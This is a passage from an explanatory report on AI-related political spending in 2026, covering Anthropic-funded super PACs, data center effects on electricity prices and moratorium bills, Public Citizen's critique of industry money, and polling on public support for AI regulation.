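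The parent organization is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) non-profit. Jobs and Democracy PAC spends on Democratic races, and Defending Our Values PAC spends on Republican ones. A third super PAC, Public First, collects donations and passes them on. Public First (2026) reported to the FEC that it raised $3.41 million and paid out $3.36 million between April and June 2026. It had made no independent expenditures by early December.

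This structure makes Public First's campaign money harder to trace than its rival's, because most of it comes from the non-profit rather than from named donors. By 30 September, Public First Action had sent $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $1 million to the Public First PAC. It had also given Defending Our Values about $4.9 million by the end of April. Those transfers total $21.3 million, roughly four-fifths of what the three super PACs took in, not counting transfers among themselves.

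The non-profit announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, which its organizers attributed to a backlash against industry attacks on candidates. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, and individuals had given the super PACs a little over $4 million. If the $80 million figure is right, the public cannot identify the source of about $55 million, although some of that may have been pledges. On these figures, Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the money by June and no more than 40 percent after its second gift in July, although Citation Needed's *Public First* describes the network as funded mainly by the company.

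Jobs and Democracy PAC, which demands transparency from AI companies, is open to criticism over its own disclosures. It also had trouble with the reports that the law does require. On 1 July the FEC questioned the PAC about late 48-hour reports from the spring, when it was spending heavily on Bores. In the PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026), the treasurer wrote that staff and vendors now had new procedures for filing on time. Such letters are routine, and none of this bears on whether companies should test their models.

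### What Anthropic and its staff gave

The gifts that Anthropic announced in 2026, and those from its staff that appear in FEC records, are these:

| Date in 2026 | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |
| 23 February | Jan Leike, researcher | Jobs and Democracy | $100,000 |
| 23 February | Jan Leike | Defending Our Values | $100,000 |
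| 4 May | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Public First PAC | $1 million |
| 8 June | Peter Lofgren, technical staff | Public First PAC | $999,900 |
| 8 June | Jan Leike | Public First PAC | $400,000 |
| 10 June | Nicholas Joseph, technical staff | Public First PAC | $250,000 |
| 11 June | Shauna Kravec, technical staff | Public First PAC | $500,000 |
| 22 June | Adam Jermyn, researcher | Public First PAC | $5,000 |
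| 21 July | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |

Anthropic's donations total $40 million, and the individuals' donations total about $3.35 million. Some accounts date Anthropic's second donation to 22 July, when Reuters published *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026).

The June gifts came just before the Manhattan primary on the 23rd. Four employees gave $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, and the Public First PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy on 12 June, according to Transformer. The PAC filed the report naming these donors on 15 July. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported Amodei's gift the next day in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, more than three weeks after the vote.

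### Does Anthropic's condition bind?

Anthropic says that neither of its $20 million gifts can go toward influencing "the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office". The February announcement did not mention this condition, and that same day Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the recipient as a group backing congressional candidates. By late May, Anthropic had clarified that the money could not pay for election advertisements, and in July it stated the condition for both gifts.

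The network can probably comply with the letter of it. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised about $60 million from sources other than Anthropic, nearly three times what it is known to have given its super PACs. Simple bookkeeping would keep Anthropic's money separate.

Money is interchangeable, however. Suppose a non-profit has $30 million from other donors and prefers to split its budget evenly between public education and elections, with $15 million for each. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. To keep an even split of its new $50 million budget, the group spends the company's $20 million and $5 million of its own on education, which leaves $25 million for elections. Its election budget has grown by $10 million, the same as if the gift had been unrestricted. The restriction would change the group's behavior only if it wanted to spend less than $20 million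 on education.

Public First Action appears to be in a similar position. By late July it claimed more than $100 million, including the second gift, and $40 million of that came with the restriction. All the money the super PACs are known to have received from the non-profit could easily have come from the remaining $60 million.

Tax law may turn the restriction into an advantage. If the IRS limits campaigning to just under half of a 501(c)(4)'s spending, a group that spent $40 million on public education could spend nearly $40 million of other donors' money on elections.

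The timing of the first transfers is suggestive but proves little. The only payment from the non-profit to its super PACs that Citation Needed lists before Anthropic's February gift was $50,000 on 24 December 2025. Between 17 and 24 February 2026, the non-profit sent them $5.5 million. But the network was active in Texas and North Carolina, which both held primaries on 3 March, so it needed the money then anyway.

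Some of the non-profit's work plainly fits Anthropic's terms. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that the group announced a project in July to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, with $15 million in funding. Other work is harder to classify. In February, one of the network's advertisements praised Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, for her efforts on children's online safety. Such an advertisement can both inform viewers about a policy and help a candidate.

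Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the companies and investors that gave more than $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates" who favor their policies. That ignores the condition Anthropic set on its donation to the non-profit, but it is close to right about the practical effect. The condition lets Anthropic say that it has not paid for advertisements for or against anyone, and the company could object if the non-profit broke it, but outsiders cannot check whether the non-profit complies. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money directly to a super PAC, with no such condition.

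### You Can Push Back and Guardrails Alliance

Two smaller super PACs joined Public First on Bores's side. One of them, You Can Push Back, depended almost entirely on Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen, who had given $3.51 million of the $3.52 million it had raised by the end of May, according to its May filing with the FEC. By then it had spent $1.9 million on independent expenditures and another $1 million on operating costs, including $350,000 for field-program consulting. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) also shows $863,265 in television advertising outside New York, for Manny Rutinel, a Democratic candidate in Colorado's 8th District.

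Larsen was opposing a method his own company had helped fund through Fairshake. His views went much further than Public First's. In October, he wanted to "shut down all the data centers" until there were regulations (KQED, *SF Billionaire Chris Larsen on AI*, 2026). *Chris Larsen* (McCormick, 2026) reports that in December he called for an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors.

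Guardrails Alliance launched on 18 June, five days before the primary. Its founders, the Democratic organizers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, drew support from technology workers, labor unions and parents. The group supports workers' rights as well as safety rules, and it attacks the political power of AI billionaires. Public First could hardly do the same, because its largest known donor is an AI company.

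According to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026), the group had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million. It spent $250,000 on two videos about the industry's campaign against Bores, which Wimbish described in The American Prospect as the group's first purchase. But Axios found that it had less than $400,000 in cash on 30 June. Most of the $5 million had probably not arrived yet, in which case the launch figure was another total that combined pledges with cash.

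After Bores lost, the Guardrails team argued in Common Dreams that Democrats should stop quietly accepting the industry's money while its super PACs defeat their colleagues, and should campaign openly against the power of AI companies. This strategy is more partisan than Carson and Stewart's.

### The precedent of Protect Our Future

Donors worried about catastrophic risks had tried something similar in 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the crypto exchange FTX, supplied most of the money for Protect Our Future, a super PAC whose stated cause was preventing pandemics. It spent about $24 million in Democratic primaries, including at least $2 million for Lucy McBath in Georgia and $1 million for Shontel Brown in Ohio, both of whom won.

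The group spent the most on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in a new Oregon district who had worked on AI policy. It spent at least $7 million for him, more than most House candidates raise. An opponent accused the group of illegally coordinating with Flynn's campaign, which the group denied. Bankman-Fried, the crypto billionaire behind the money, became an issue in the race, and Flynn finished a distant second. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from its customers.

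Public First has more donors than Protect Our Future had, supports both parties and, unlike Protect Our Future, faces an organized opponent. But Jobs and Democracy repeated the riskiest part of Protect Our Future's plan by putting most of its budget behind one candidate in one primary. The precedent also shows that relying on a single fortune makes a cause vulnerable. FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, which gave critics of the safety movement a convenient way to link the two companies, though Anthropic had no part in the fraud.

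### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that those rules serve them instead. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Citation Needed reports the milder suggestion that Anthropic wants policies that would benefit its business.

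Critics usually charge that Anthropic wants to burden small competitors with paperwork. Anthropic replies that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models and that such rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. The first point is good, since the California and New York laws do focus on large developers. The second is weaker, because a rule can burden a company and still help it by burdening its rivals more. Anthropic already publishes safety policies and tests its models, so a law requiring both would add little work for it, while a competitor just above the size threshold might have to create a whole department to comply.

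Anthropic also has a plain commercial interest in the foreign-policy part of its program. It wants the U.S. government to tighten chip controls and curb distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. If these measures succeeded, they would hold back Chinese companies that sell cheaper alternatives to Claude.

If competition punishes caution, a cautious company will want a law that makes its rivals equally careful, and will profit from it. Sincerity and self-interest would therefore lead Anthropic to lobby in much the same way, and neither motive would settle whether the rules are good. It is more useful to look at who else supports them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which they would have had reason to welcome if it had protected large developers in general.

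Some of those companies' employees have given money to the other side. Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave the Public First PAC $250,000, and Todor Markov of Meta's AI laboratory gave Jobs and Democracy $50,000. In August, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) described a split within OpenAI, though Transformer lists only one gift from an OpenAI employee to the Public First PAC, for $5,000. These donors had little to gain from helping a competitor. Anthropic employees gave far more, but they work for the company that the rules are supposed to favor, so their gifts are weaker evidence that its motives are public-spirited.

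## The case against data centers and against AI money in politics

Leading the Future and Public First disagree about who should write the rules for AI and how strict they should be, but neither network campaigns for a halt to data centers, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic need more of these buildings. Many people who live near proposed sites want fewer data centers, and a few politicians want a national pause. Other critics object to the networks themselves because they think no industry should buy influence over its own rules, even to get rules the critics would like.

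### Why towns object

Large data centers run day and night, and neighbors complain about the hum of cooling fans and the exhaust from backup diesel generators. Many sites evaporate water to cool the servers. One site can take a large share of a small town's supply, though the national total is small compared with farm irrigation. Latitude Media also describes resentment at turning over so much land to "an often faceless tech giant". Taxpayers subsidize many of the projects, because dozens of states exempt the servers from sales tax. Virginia gave up more than $900 million this way in fiscal 2023.

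Opponents often add that data centers will run software that may take their jobs. A county board can refuse a building permit for a data center but has no power over a chatbot made in San Francisco. Local voters can therefore stop data centers more easily than any other part of the AI industry, which probably explains why people with very different complaints about AI have joined in opposing them.

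More than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums on data centers by March 2026, and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. These counts come from an advocate, but Utility Dive also reported growing opposition that summer and the cancellation of some major projects.

### Do data centers raise household power bills?

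The most common complaint about data centers from politicians of both parties is that they raise electricity bills. Data centers used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024 and may use 9 to 17 percent by 2030, according to Electric Power Research Institute figures cited in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026). This much new demand can either raise or lower electricity prices.

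Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its lines and substations and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours. If the existing lines can carry the load, the same $100 million is spread over more sales and the charge falls to 8 cents. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new equipment and divides the cost among all its customers, the charge rises to 12 cents. The effect on other customers' bills therefore depends on whether the grid has room for the data center and, if it doesn't, who pays for the new equipment.

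Until 2024 the grid mostly had spare capacity. Watten and colleagues estimate that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5 percent between 2015 and 2024. Companies may build where they expect power to stay cheap, which would distort a simple comparison of states, so the researchers used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centers follow the cables, but today's electricity prices could not have influenced the 1947 plans.

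This method works only if highway mileage has no other link to power prices, after allowing for population and economic output, which is hard to prove. The plausible range for the estimated fall is also wide, from 1.4 to 12.1 percent, and a simpler comparison within states gave a fall of only 0.3 percent. Two of the three researchers work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund. The evidence that data centers lowered bills is therefore fairly weak, but the evidence that they did not raise them much is better, because a separate study reached a similar result with a different method.

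New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) followed household bills across 24 states from 2014 to 2024. It found that bills in ZIP codes with a data center were about $2.09 a month higher, on an average of $164. When the comparison used only places that had started with similar bills, the gap shrank to 90 cents, too small to distinguish from chance. Utilities set rates across their whole territory, so comparing territories is more informative, and that comparison showed no clear effect either.

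Both studies end in 2024, just before the strongest evidence on the other side. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. It sets the price by auction, normally three years ahead. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next, and it has been $325 or more in each auction since, according to State of New Jersey (2026). Customers began paying the higher price in June 2025, so neither study could have detected it.

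PJM's independent monitor, Joseph Bowring, says data centers account for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the July 2026 capacity auction and $29.4 billion of the cost of the last four auctions. The $6.3 billion comes to about $94 a year for each of the roughly 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay much of it. PJM (2026) points out that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are only part of a household's bill.

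Much of this money pays for power capacity for data centers that do not exist yet. Utility Dive reported that the monitor traced $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion data center cost in the December 2025 auction to unbuilt sites that might open by mid-2027. If some of those sites never open, households will have paid for capacity that those sites never used.

Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, concedes that data centers helped raise PJM's prices but argues that the circumstances do not apply elsewhere. PJM's auction rules are unusual, but tight supply can raise prices under other rules too. In *Processing Power*, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modeled the cost of meeting demand in every hour from 2021 to 2025, with and without data centers, and found that data centers had raised wholesale prices by an average of 2 to 6 percent nationwide. By 2028 the increase could reach 20 percent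 with moderate construction, or 50 percent if companies build all the data centers they have proposed and use them heavily.

These results are compatible with flat household bills. The model for 2021–2025 takes the existing power plants as given, so it leaves out plants that utilities built because they expected the demand. It also covers only the cost of generating power, not the cost of power lines, where an extra customer can help keep bills down.

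The most detailed forecast is for Texas. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects that would together draw 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In its main case, households would pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour in summer, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather is used. About two-thirds of it comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines. If developers could put gas plants next to the data centers, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents.

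Companies will probably not build all 371 projects, but the increase for households would not shrink in proportion. With only a quarter of the announced load, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents with the full load.

Politicians who blamed data centers for the nationwide rise in electricity bills before 2025 were probably wrong, but it is accurate to blame them for part of the recent increase in New Jersey or Pennsylvania. Warning of higher bills in the next few years is reasonable almost anywhere that demand grows faster than supply. The effect on the wider economy would be modest. Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026), in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, estimate that data center demand would add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to inflation in 2030.

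### What the developers offer

Developers reply that data centers pay a great deal of tax and need few public services, such as schools. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that data centers supplied as much as 31 percent of local revenue in the established markets it studied. The argument is strong where a county collects property tax on the equipment. It is weaker for the state, which gives up the sales tax, and for neighboring counties, which get some of the noise but no tax revenue.

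The jobs argument for data centers is strong during construction but weak afterward. The same commission reported that a typical building employs up to 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it opens. Kay and colleagues, in their study of wholesale prices, cite research showing that state tax incentives attract data centers without a matching increase in local technology jobs.

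Data centers divide organized labor. Construction unions, whose members build and wire the sites, have generally supported them, while unions whose members fear automation have less reason to. In his office's *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026), Rep. André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, tried to speak to both groups, saying that data centers could create "good union jobs" but could also eliminate jobs.

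The industry argues that large electricity customers help pay for a grid that needed repair anyway. NetChoice, a technology trade group, blames rising bills on old equipment, extreme weather, renewable energy mandates and the closure of power plants. It points to Virginia, where data centers use over 20 percent of the electricity and household rates rose about as much as the national average. That comparison uses data up to 2024, and Virginia is part of PJM, a regional grid that covers several states.

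Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House on 4 March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring told Utility Dive that they could not keep the pledge in PJM under its current rules, because every customer in the region buys capacity in the same auction. A company can pay for its own substation and still raise the auction price for everyone else. Bowring proposes making data centers contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction.

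### A moratorium until Congress acts

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, want to temporarily stop all data center construction. They announced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

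The bill would prohibit new AI data centers and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passed a law with safeguards to keep unsafe AI products off the market, share the economic gains with workers, and prevent higher utility prices and environmental damage. The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

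Household electricity costs are thus only one of several reasons for the moratorium bill, and better electricity pricing would not satisfy its sponsors, who want bargaining power. Companies can now keep building data centers while Congress does nothing. A moratorium would stop construction until Congress passed an AI law, which would give the companies' lobbyists a reason to push for one. Public First's supporters defend state AI laws with similar reasoning, but a moratorium would put far more pressure on the companies and do far more damage if Congress stalled. Under the Senate's 60-vote threshold, 41 senators could block such a law and keep the ban in place for years.

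Another objection is that the servers would move abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of AI computing equipment to countries without comparable safeguards. The ban would slow countries that depend on American chips, but it would do much less to stop China, which makes its own.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites AI executives who have spoken in favor of slowing down, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both said they would slow down if other countries did too, a condition the bill lacks. The Associated Press, in a report carried in WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

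### Republicans against the White House

President Trump wants data centers built quickly and has said he never wants Americans to pay higher electricity bills because of them. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wanted to turn that pledge into law with a bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act on 11 February 2026. The bill would require new data centers to use power sources separate from the grid and give existing ones ten years to leave it, E&E News reported. "They can absolutely afford to pay for their own electricity, and they should," Hawley said, as quoted by KBIA (2026).

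The bill is appealing because a data center that never connects to the grid cannot leave households paying for its power lines. But it also can't help pay for existing lines, which is how data centers may have held electricity bills down before 2025. Private gas plants would still compete with utilities for fuel and scarce turbines. The Texas model supports a less drastic arrangement, with the gas plants next to the data centers but connected to the grid. Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reported that the bill has caused plenty of argument among AI and energy interests.

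Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida won passage of SB 484, a law regulating large data centers, and signed it on 7 May 2026 after votes of 31–6 in the state Senate and 92–16 in the House, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026). The law required utilities to file new rates by 1 October that keep the costs of large data centers away from other customers. It also preserves local governments' power to reject projects and covers water use and public disclosure. Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026) adds that a state research office must report on the industry by July 2027.

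The law that Florida's Republicans passed to shield households from the cost of AI's electricity was a compromise with the president's side. State House members rewrote it after talks with the White House, according to a Florida Politics report relayed by Kiowa County Press. DeSantis had also wanted a law to protect consumers from harm by AI products, but that bill failed in both the regular session and a special one, Turner (2026) reported in *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*.

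The industry was still unhappy. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, its trade group, said the Trump administration was looking for collaborative solutions while DeSantis was "moving in the opposite direction", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration*. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reported that Leading the Future helped fund a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running to succeed DeSantis.

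Republicans in Congress had no agreed position. Hawley wanted to force data centers off the grid, while the White House preferred voluntary pledges that let construction continue.

### Democrats who want the investment

Democratic governors face a similar conflict. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania has recruited data center companies and in June 2025 celebrated Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on sites in the state. He also pressed PJM to limit its auction prices. The resulting cap saved customers $3.2 billion in the December 2025 auction, according to the monitor's analysis in Utility Dive.

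Capping electricity prices conflicts with attracting data centers. A cap limits household bills now, but PJM uses high prices to persuade investors to build power plants, and Pennsylvania will need more plants if it keeps attracting data centers. Governor Shapiro's position is still easy to understand, because he wants the construction jobs this year and must also answer for the bills.

The party's left thinks this kind of balance is a mistake. In *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro of Make the Road Action, which organizes working-class Latino voters, urge Democrats to tax AI companies, guarantee jobs to workers who fear automation and stop courting the industry. Other Democrats found a position between Shapiro's and Sanders's. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*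 (2026) reported that the party's winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia took a hard line on data centers.

### Public Citizen's case against single-industry super PACs

Llerena and Oshiro object to the AI industry's political spending as well as its data centers. Public Citizen has made the fullest case against that spending. Claypool (2026), in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, describes super PACs that put one industry's interests ahead of any party or candidate. Claypool names Fairshake for crypto, Leading the Future for AI and Win for America for online betting.

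Companies in those industries, together with the large technology firms, gave $294 million to super PACs for the 2026 elections, according to FEC data through March. That was 57 percent of the $517 million in disclosed corporate money, which was already nearly triple what corporations gave in all of the 2022 midterms. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) raised the corporate total to $646 million after the next round of filings.

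Only about $175 million of the $517 million went to the three single-industry groups. MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump, received $120.6 million from corporations, including $35 million from Crypto.com. A company that wants something from the government can also give to the president's super PAC, so single-industry groups have added to older corporate giving without replacing it.

The figures also depend on what counts as corporate. Claypool treats Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million as the company's money. If the firm's founders gave it personally, Leading the Future had taken almost no corporate money, though it would still be just as much an industry group. Claypool's table of AI money also leaves out Public First because Anthropic gave to the network's non-profit, so counting only disclosed money makes the more secretive donor look better.

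The argument against AI money does not depend on these totals. An AI company will always be more willing to spend on the few clauses of a bill that affect it heavily than voters will, because each voter has a small stake in thousands of bills. The company also doesn't have to spend in every race, because lawmakers who have watched a colleague lose may fear being targeted too. Molly White told WYSU that whichever AI network won would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

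On this view, Public First's support for stricter rules hardly matters. If a safety law passed because lawmakers feared Anthropic's allies, a company would still have helped buy it, and the next company might want something worse. The Nation put Public First Action among the new "dark money" groups in the same survey that criticized Leading the Future's allies.

### Protected speech and rival donors

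Defenders of the spending cite *Citizens United*, in which the Supreme Court held that the government may not suppress political speech because the speaker is a corporation, and that voters can judge the message for themselves. Unions and environmental groups use the same freedom. AI companies also know more about their technology than most legislators do, and silencing them would remove useful arguments along with self-serving ones.

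That is a good reason Congress cannot simply ban the advertisements, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. The Constitution protects plenty of speech that is bad for politics. The Court also assumed that voters know who is speaking, and they often don't when the money passes through a non-profit.

Claypool supports three remedies. The DISCLOSE Act would reveal more donors, and it is the safest legally because the Court upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United*. The Abolish Super PACs Act would limit donations to super PACs, so it would have to overcome the *SpeechNow* decision. A constitutional amendment could overturn *Citizens United*, but three-quarters of the states would have to ratify it. None of these would end the industry's influence, because companies also lobby. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Issue One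 figures reported by WYSU.

The other defense of AI money is that rival donors check each other. Anthropic gave this as part of its reason for its first gift to Public First Action, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to regulation and that it did not want to sit on the sidelines. If one side will spend regardless, a candidate it opposes is probably better off with a defender. Crypto's critics had no comparable defender in 2024.

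OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposite sides of the dispute over state safety laws, but OpenAI and Anthropic both want more computing power, so their rivalry does not extend to data centers. Pennsylvanians who want a separate power auction, or no data center at all, have no donor on that scale. The closest was Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who wanted to shut down every data center until there were regulations, but his super PAC was a small fraction of the size of either side's network.

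## Do voters want AI regulated?

Most Americans wanted more regulation of AI in 2026, including most Republicans and most Democrats. Their views were much less clear on whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI, the question that had started the election spending.

### Too little and too fast

Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. According to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65 percent said too little, 26 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. People who expected AI to do harm were the most likely to say too little, but 43 percent of those who expected very positive effects gave the same answer.

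Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults conducted from 17 to 23 February. In it, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent at about the right pace and 2 percent too slowly. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports similar results from a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64 percent said too quickly and 8 percent too slowly.

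The highest figure came from a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76 percent of respondents, and 73 percent of those who used AI every day, thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. All four pollsters recruit their panels by random sampling, which is generally more reliable than polling online volunteers.

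The lowest share saying there is too little regulation of AI, 45 percent, comes from a June poll of 2,585 registered voters for the news service The Center Square. In that poll, 13 percent said there was too much and 23 percent about the right amount. Annenberg repeated its own question in June and July and got 68 percent, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Much of the difference comes from people who gave no opinion, who made up about 19 percent of The Center Square's sample and 1 percent of Annenberg's. Among those who gave an opinion, 56 percent in The Center Square's poll and 69 percent in Annenberg's said too little. The wording may account for some of the rest, since a question about what the government "has done" also draws criticism from people who are unhappy with the government in general.

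Somewhere between half and three-quarters of Americans probably wanted more regulation. In both polls, people who said too little outnumbered those who said too much by more than three to one.

### When the worry began

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, then jumped to 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. But among adults under 30, the share kept rising, from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in June 2026.

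Gallup's surveys with Bentley University show a temporary drop in concern about AI that Pew's do not. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who believed AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. American opinion has therefore not turned steadily against AI. Most of the change happened in a single year, and some of it reversed for a while.

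The majority for regulation also predates the super PACs. In a 2024 Pew survey cited in Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026), 58 percent of respondents answered "not far enough" on AI regulation and 21 percent answered "too far". YouGov found the same year that 72 percent wanted more regulation of the AI industry, a higher share than for any other industry, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

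Demand for regulation may have grown a little since. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent wanted more regulation in October, up six points from December 2025, while 12 percent wanted less. Navigator works with progressive groups, but it ran both polls, so any slant probably affected both results. Its respondents still ranked AI behind inflation and the economy. Annenberg's rise from 65 to 68 percent is too small to distinguish from chance.

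### Rules from a government they distrust

In the February survey, 67 percent of Americans told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. It seems odd that people would want more regulation from a government they expect to regulate badly.

However, the two answers may often express the same complaint. Someone who thinks a city has failed to inspect its restaurants has good reason both to want more inspections and to doubt the inspectors. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly, and that most wanted the government to write new rules.

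A simpler explanation is that people distrust AI companies even more than they distrust the government, but the evidence is mixed. In the Southern California survey, 71 percent did not trust big tech companies at all to do what was best for society in developing data centers, and 59 percent said the same of the national government. In Pew's survey, by contrast, 59 percent lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, eight points fewer than lacked confidence in the government. The surveys do not contradict each other, because Pew asked about AI in general and counted people with only a little confidence as lacking it, but they do not show that companies are always less trusted.

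Many people would rather have independent experts check AI systems. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72 percent said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48 percent said the government should, and 37 percent said each company should test its own. Vigers and Lall also reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 97 percent thought AI safety should be subject to some rules. Fifty-four percent said the government should write those rules, and 53 percent said companies should write them together. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Navigator also found that people trusted independent experts most to regulate AI.

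Even with outside testing, people would still have to rely on the government to decide what happens to a model that fails. Most Americans seem willing to give officials that power. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 80 percent supported federal authority to block a risky system. A poll described in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) found that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, although the word "bipartisan" may have increased support.

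*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) draws on a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States. It found that trust in government had no measurable effect on whether people thought AI required regulation. How risky they believed AI to be mattered much more.

### How far apart the parties' voters are

Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats and less eager to regulate it, but most still want more regulation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* adds figures on confidence from before and after the change of president.

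| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Feb.–Mar. 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| Government is doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin) | Oct. 2026 | 86% | 68% |
| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | Sept. 2026 | 76% | 54% |
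| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | Feb. 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
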